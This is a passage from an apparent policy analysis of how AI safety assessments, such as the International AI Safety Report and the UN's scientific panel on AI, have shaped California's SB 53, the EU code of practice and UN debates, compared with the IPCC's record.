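The Safety Report's influence can therefore be traced to a law, though only through an intermediary. California might well have passed a similar law anyway. SB 1047 had already targeted catastrophic harms, and Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 three weeks before the first full Safety Report appeared. The Safety Report probably shaped the reasons for the law more than the decision to pass one.

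Politics also limited what the experts achieved. Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party evaluations a key instrument, but to satisfy opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

It is harder to show that SB 53 has changed what developers do. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A company that publishes a framework under SB 53 might have done so without the law. Incident reports would be better evidence, because developers have less reason to volunteer them. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of these reports every year.

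### The European code of practice

By contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has obvious personal links to the Safety Report but does not cite it. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) commits signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

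All four risks also appear in the Safety Report, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code. Two more of the chapter's nine chairs and vice-chairs, Marietje Schaake and Daniel Privitera, advised on the 2026 Safety Report. But Samwald and colleagues never mention the Safety Report. They say they took account of "international approaches" when choosing the four risks, and for those approaches they refer to the AI Act, which the EU adopted seven months before the first full edition of the Safety Report.

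So the code can't count as a documented use of the Safety Report. The report may still have influenced it, since people who have spent a year on an assessment can bring its ideas into a meeting without citing it. Counting citations will miss this influence. Earlier drafts of the list of risks, with the drafters' reasons for each change, would be much better evidence.

The code does leave room for later assessments. When signatories identify risks, they must consider relevant information from the EU's AI Office, its panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the AI Office endorsed the Safety Report or the UN Panel's reports, signatories would have to consider them too. This would give an assessment more practical force than another summit presentation, without requiring governments to approve its text.

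### Geneva in July and New York in September

There is weaker evidence that governments use the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reported that the Panel would present its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A presentation shows only that governments had the chance to hear the findings, and it is weaker evidence than a citation because the UN organised both the Panel and the meeting. Better evidence would be a text in which governments adopted one of the Panel's findings, or a ministry citing the Panel's work as its reason for changing a plan.

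Guterres told reporters at the launch of the July report, "We can no longer say we did not know." Campaigners may find this useful to quote at governments that do nothing, but it does not show that any government has accepted the findings.

Many leaders raised concerns about AI during the September General Assembly week, but their speeches are not yet evidence that they used the Panel's work. The Panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach as leaders gathered, and 135 of them mentioned such concerns. However, the breach had been public for two months, so a leader who had only read the news could have given the same speech. A fair test would be to search the speeches for something specific to the brief, such as its finding that no single company or government sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

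The Safety Report's use at summits is also mostly ceremonial. Ministers from the United Kingdom and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and India's Ashwini Vaishnaw described it as helpful in shaping national strategies. A foreword publicly endorses the report, but it requires little of a government and doesn't commit it to any action.

### The 117–2 vote and American absence

Governments can also reject an assessment before reading it. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and the European allies of the United States voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote.

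The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so her complaint about dictating does not quite apply to it. But she was disputing the UN's right to be involved at all, and better science would not resolve that objection. The Panel had not yet met, so its work could not have caused the opposition.

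The American objection matters more than the vote count suggests. According to UN News, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies from the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The Panel can usefully inform the other 191 governments, but most of them can't inspect or restrict a frontier developer at its headquarters.

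The United States is also missing from Bengio and colleagues' list of countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. They don't say whether Washington refused an invitation or just failed to send a name, so its absence shouldn't be treated as a second formal protest like the vote in New York.

American experts have kept working on both assessments. The UN Panel includes two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Bommasani and Singer, who led the writing of the California study, both joined the Safety Report's writing group for 2026. SB 53 also shows that states can use such assessments even when the national government is hostile or indifferent. California's legislators regulate many of the most important AI companies, and they did not need federal approval to adopt an argument from an assessment.

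### Members, donors and disclosure

Governments disagreed about their own role in the UN Panel, but they broadly agreed that technology companies should not influence it. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations found that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the private sector among members' backgrounds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a central committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government.

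A complete ban would exclude some of the people who know most about frontier systems. The Panel could keep most of that expertise by requiring members to disclose their interests and withdraw from passages that affect their employers, but someone has to write and enforce those rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides the conflict-of-interest policy. The UN Panel's founding resolution left procedure open, so the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to settle it. Rich countries had opposed any formal channel for governments in order to keep the Panel independent. As a result, no outside body can make members disclose their interests.

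Funding raises the same problem. Tucker and colleagues point out that the July report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. It also omits declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while an IPCC standing committee reviews them confidentially. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to follow the agency's more open model, pool its funding so that no donor pays for a particular output, and separate its scientific work from the UN office that houses its secretariat. They say that missing disclosures are not evidence of capture.

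The dispute grew in September, four days after the Panel released its first brief, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a Byline Times investigation, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, though this is not an admission that they changed a finding. The brief concerned an OpenAI failure and criticised basic security lapses, so it is hard to read as a favour to the company. Donors could still subtly influence which subjects the Panel picks. Tucker and colleagues had already complained that the July report emphasised catastrophic risks without explaining how the Panel ranked its topics. Outsiders could use a published explanation to check for that kind of influence, which they can't do with a list of donors.

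The UN launched a second body at almost the same time, which made its position harder to explain. According to Common Dreams, the AI for Good Global Commission was due to first meet in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Global Dialogue closed, with Salesforce's chief executive as co-chair and Amazon's among its members. The commission is separate from the scientific panel, but an official who hears that a UN group on AI is full of technology executives may not know which group that is.

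### Who disappears from the definition

Salvaggio thinks the Panel's definition of AI contains a bias that no disclosure form would reveal. His comparison with earlier official definitions shows where the wording no longer mentions people. This report adds the California row from the text of SB 53.

| Definition | Where objectives come from | Whether someone designed the system |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | "Designed to operate" with some autonomy |
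| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | "Designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| California SB 53, 2025 | "Explicit or implicit" | "Engineered or machine-based" |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Salvaggio notes that the Panel contradicts its own definition elsewhere in the July report by attributing harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

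California's SB 53 partly supports his prediction that policymakers will copy the omission. Much of its wording closely follows the OECD's 2023 definition, so official definitions do spread into law. But the law places every important duty on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who trains or has begun to train a powerful model. Legislators copied a definition that barely mentions people and still held people responsible, because they dealt with liability in a separate clause. The Panel's definition is more likely to affect how officials talk about AI than whom they regulate, but that is still a good reason to add half a sentence about designers to the next edition.

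Salvaggio also objects that warnings about existential risk serve the industry as free advertising. But the industry was divided over SB 53, a law based on such warnings. Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. If the warnings only helped companies, more of their lobbyists would have welcomed the law.

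### What the IPCC has changed

The IPCC has a much longer record, which is strong on the first three levels. Negotiators rarely dispute its summaries, and its first assessment was the basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, which is about as clear an effect on a rule as an assessment can have. Governments have also argued at length over the timetable of the next assessment, which suggests that they think it matters, since they would have little reason to delay a report they expected everyone to ignore.

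Government decisions also influence assessments. Countries had already adopted the 1.5 °C goal when they asked the IPCC to report on it, so the report could not have caused their decision, but it did give campaigners and ministries a reference point.

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. Critics usually object that governments have accepted the IPCC's assessments without doing enough about them. This is a good reason not to expect agreement on the facts to settle what to do. It is a weaker argument against the IPCC itself, because nobody knows how high emissions would have been without it, and cutting them meant replacing the energy supply of entire economies. The ozone panels advised on a problem that was cheaper to solve, and their members could see the effect of their advice much sooner.

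The comparison suggests that expectations for AI should be low at the fourth level. A government that approves every line about loss of control can still decide that falling behind a rival is the greater danger. Lovelace expressed that priority openly in the February speech, referring to technologies that will "determine economic and strategic competition".

### Panels that no government asked for

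Delphi studies and forecasting panels have no mandate, and their clearest effect so far is on other assessments. A minister who reads the Safety Report or the UN Panel's work may unknowingly be relying on the Forecasting Research Institute.

No law or code discussed here is based on a particular Delphi study or forecast, but European rules allow companies to use them. Under the code of practice by Samwald and colleagues, developers must estimate when they expect their models to reach the next level of risk, and they may use aggregate forecasts and surveys to do so. The code also suggests expert panels as a source of information about risks. When companies set a safety margin, they must allow for uncertainty in their assessments, for example by considering the past accuracy of similar assessments, which is hard to judge without scored forecasts.

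Timing partly explains the lack of influence. Saeri and colleagues published their Delphi study in June 2026, nine months after SB 53 became law, and LEAP had barely started when the European code came out.

Mismatched definitions are another obstacle, and an easier one to fix. SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, 51 deaths would be "substantial" harm and a loss of $1 billion would be "severe". Their catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, and the persuasion tournament's started at around 800 million deaths. A Californian official could not use either set of probabilities to judge the risks that the law covers. The organisers could give regulators a usable estimate by asking their next panel one extra question with the legal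 threshold.

### Involvement, timing or content

These cases allow a rough comparison of three explanations for why governments use some assessments and not others.

| Assessment | Role of governments | Decision waiting for it | Strongest documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC's first report, 1990 | Commissioned and accepted it | Negotiation of a climate convention | Basis of a treaty |
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Commissioned it and nominated advisers | California's replacement for SB 1047 | Part of the reasoning behind a law |
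| UN Panel's report, July 2026 | Appointed the members | A forum for discussion | Presentation to governments |
| Forecasting Research Institute's work | None | The 2026 Safety Report | Evidence in that report |

Government involvement does not explain well which assessments governments trust and use. The UN Panel has a stronger mandate than the Safety Report but has achieved less, and California made the most use of a report despite having no seat on its advisory panel. Involvement may matter more for treaties, where every party needs to trust the text, than for a single legislature that can choose its own experts.

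An assessment's content clearly helped it influence policy in California. The evidence dilemma gave a governor who had just vetoed a stricter bill a justification for collecting information without first settling how dangerous AI is. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies avoid prescribing policy while making their work directly applicable to decisions, and presenting the dilemma did both. But the UN Panel's July report contains the same dilemma, and no comparable law has followed from it.

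The best explanation is that these assessments were available when somebody had a decision to draft and needed a text to start from. This is a narrower point about timing than supporters of deadline-driven reports usually make. Bommasani and colleagues needed an account of AI risk in early 2025, and the first full Safety Report came out seven weeks before they circulated their draft. The climate negotiators of 1990 were in a similar position, but the Panel's audience at the meeting in Geneva had no such task.

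Four cases are too few to establish this. Overlap in the people involved is a serious alternative explanation, since Bengio reviewed the California draft, chaired a working group on the European code and chairs the Safety Report. The comparison is also unfair to the UN Panel, because its July report is only five months old. The first sign of the Safety Report in a law came eight months after publication, and the Panel's report won't be that old until March 2027.

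California will provide a better test of whether timing or personal connections matter more. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Assessment bodies therefore know in advance what question the department must answer and by when. If the department relies on whichever assessment is most recent, even one with no ties to California, the case that timing matters will be much stronger. If it returns to the work of people who advised on the original law, personal connections will look more important.
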